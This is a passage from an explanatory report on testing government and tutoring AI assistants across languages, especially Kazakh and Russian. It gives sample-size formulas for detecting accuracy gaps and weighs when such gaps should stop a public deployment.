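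Ahn's proposal for eGov GPT is a good model for the office. For each service, native speakers would write the same realistic situations separately in Kazakh and in Russian, without translating. The two versions can be compared because the person in each needs the same thing. Testers would type and speak the requests at the terminals that visitors use, and requests that mix the two languages would form a separate group. Testers would record whether the assistant led the visitor to the right service and whether it called a human consultant when it should have. Correctness would be judged against official procedures.

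The test should use the same model that the public will use. Developers often demonstrate a service with the strongest model, then save money by switching to a cheaper one or reducing its reasoning effort, which can widen the gap in a weaker language severalfold. The test should also include the system's instructions and any documents it looks up, since these affect the results too. Suppliers replace their models every few months, so the office needs to keep the test questions and rerun them after each change, preferably without publishing them, so that they don't end up in training data.

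People who speak the language should grade the answers. Another model can do a first pass, but models judge some languages less reliably than others, and one that writes odd Kannada may fail to detect it in other models' answers. Human graders also disagree, as the editing of the lesson plans showed, so at least some of the answers should go to two graders who can't see each other's marks. If they agree on only 90% of the answers, readers should give little weight to a two-point difference between languages.

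### How many questions?

Suppose an assistant would answer 90% of all possible requests correctly in Russian and 85% in Kazakh. A test on a handful of questions could easily miss this gap or even show it the wrong way round. The number of questions needed in each language is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 limits the chance of announcing a gap that doesn't exist to 5%. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it does exist, which statisticians call 80% power. For 90% and 85%, the sum is

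*n* = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025 ≈ 680

The number depends mostly on the size of the gap:

| True accuracies | Questions per language |
|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | about 200 |
| 95% and 90% | about 430 |
| 90% and 85% | about 680 |
| 90% and 87% | about 1,770 |
| 86% and 84% | about 5,000 |

The last row shows the accuracies reported for eGov AI. Even if the 86% was for Russian, a test with 2,475 questions in each language would have had only an even chance of detecting such a small difference between Kazakh and Russian.

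Using the same situations in both languages reduces the number, because a hard request tends to be hard in either language. What counts then is how often the assistant succeeds in one language and fails in the other. Let *b* be the share of situations it handles correctly only in Russian, and *c* the share it handles correctly only in Kazakh:

*n* = 7.84 × [*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²] / (*b* − *c*)²

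If *b* is 8% and *c* is 3%, the gap is still five points, but about 340 pairs are enough. If success in one language were unrelated to success in the other, the formula would give 680 again. A school can estimate *b* and *c* from a first batch of 50 or 100 pairs before it pays for the rest.

Asking the same question repeatedly is a poor substitute for writing more questions. Ten testers who try each of 68 situations produce 680 answers, but answers to the same situation resemble each other. If the correlation between them is 0.5, those 680 answers carry about as much information as 124 separate situations:

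effective number = 680 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 124

Small tests are especially risky for weaker languages, because officials may read "no significant difference" as "no difference". With 200 separate questions per language, a test would miss a gap between 90% and 85% accuracy about two times in three. Publishing the range of gaps consistent with the results is better. An office could then require, for example, that the upper end of that range stay below five points.

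A test can miss rare but serious errors. If graders find no dangerous answer among 300 replies, the true rate could still be as high as 1% (at 95% confidence). A health service that answers 10,000 questions a month might then give as many as 100 dangerous answers, so it would need human checks on risky topics however good its average score.

### When should a gap stop a programme?

People who agree on how much worse a model performs in one language than in another can still disagree about what to do. Some compare its performance in a language with its performance in English or in the country's other official language. On this view, a state that gives Russian speakers a good assistant owes Kazakh speakers an equally good one. If the state accepts a worse one, the supplier has little reason to improve it, and the people who get the worse service are often those who already had less.

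Others compare the model with the help people would have without it. If a school in Tonk has no mathematics teacher, they argue, the tutor's even better performance in English doesn't help its pupils. *Structural Silence (2026)* offers some support for this view from education research. It cites an experiment in which 294 students in higher education learned less when the material was in a foreign language, and concludes that a rural Bengali speaker needs explanations in Bengali to learn at all. This is a good reason to prefer a Bengali tutor to an English one even if it is slightly less accurate. But the experiment varied the language of the teaching and not its accuracy, so it doesn't show how many errors would cancel the benefit.

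A rough calculation shows what the second comparison requires. Count the benefit of a right answer as 1, the harm of a wrong one as *h*, and the value of the help people would otherwise get as *a*. If the model is right in a share *L* of cases, it does more good than the existing help when

*L* − (1 − *L*) × *h* > *a*, or *L* > (*a* + *h*) / (1 + *h*)

| Harm of a wrong answer | Value of existing help | Accuracy needed |
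|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% |
| 9 | 0 | 90% |
| 9 | 0.5 | 95% |

The first row might describe homework help for a pupil with no one else to ask, and the last row might describe a medical question where a nurse is available. The formula doesn't include accuracy in English, so a tutor that scores 80% in Telugu may be well worth using for homework in that language even if it scores 95% in English. An assistant that scores 92% in both languages may still be unfit to give medical advice in either.

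Rewarding equal performance across languages can favor a poor tutor. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost no gap between languages because it gave away most answers in all of them.

In the second comparison, supporters tend to set *a* to zero, but it seldom is. Randomised research described by J-PAL, a network of researchers who evaluate social programmes, found that pupils in Rajasthan's public schools scored higher in mathematics and Hindi after 18 months with adaptive learning software. Darsel costs about a dollar per pupil a year. A ministry should compare a new chatbot with what the same money would buy, not only with doing nothing. Sometimes the best alternative may be no software. Pokidaev (2026), in *Tokayev Criticizes Delays in Kazakhstan's School AI Rollout*, notes that Norway has restricted generative AI for younger pupils because of concerns about basic skills, which would remain even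 if the models worked perfectly in Norwegian.

The help pupils already have is also imperfect. Officials in Kazakhstan found around 700 errors in school textbooks, some of which still called the capital by its former name (Pokidaev, 2026, *Kazakhstan Tests AI After Finding 700 Errors in School Textbooks*). Nobody proposes withdrawing all textbooks until they are free of mistakes. But a teacher can correct a printed error once for the whole class because every pupil sees the same one, while a chatbot may make a different mistake with each pupil.

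A second difficulty is that introducing a model changes what other help is available. In Kazakhstan's new service centres, terminals with eGov GPT and other self-service equipment take up 70% of the floor, and consultants work in 20% of it. If the assistant is worse in Kazakh, Kazakh speakers can't simply go back to the counters that used to be there. They may get less help than before, even if the assistant looked better than nothing when the ministry approved it.

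For that reason, the decision to start using a model should probably depend on how it compares with existing help, provided that help stays available. A Telugu tutor that supplements teachers can be introduced despite a sizeable gap between languages. A system that replaces staff needs to meet a much stricter standard, and the comparison between languages becomes decisive, because a citizen who gets worse service has no alternative. Until eGov GPT has results for both languages, the safest course would be to keep enough Kazakh-speaking consultants in every centre and record how often visitors from each language group need them.
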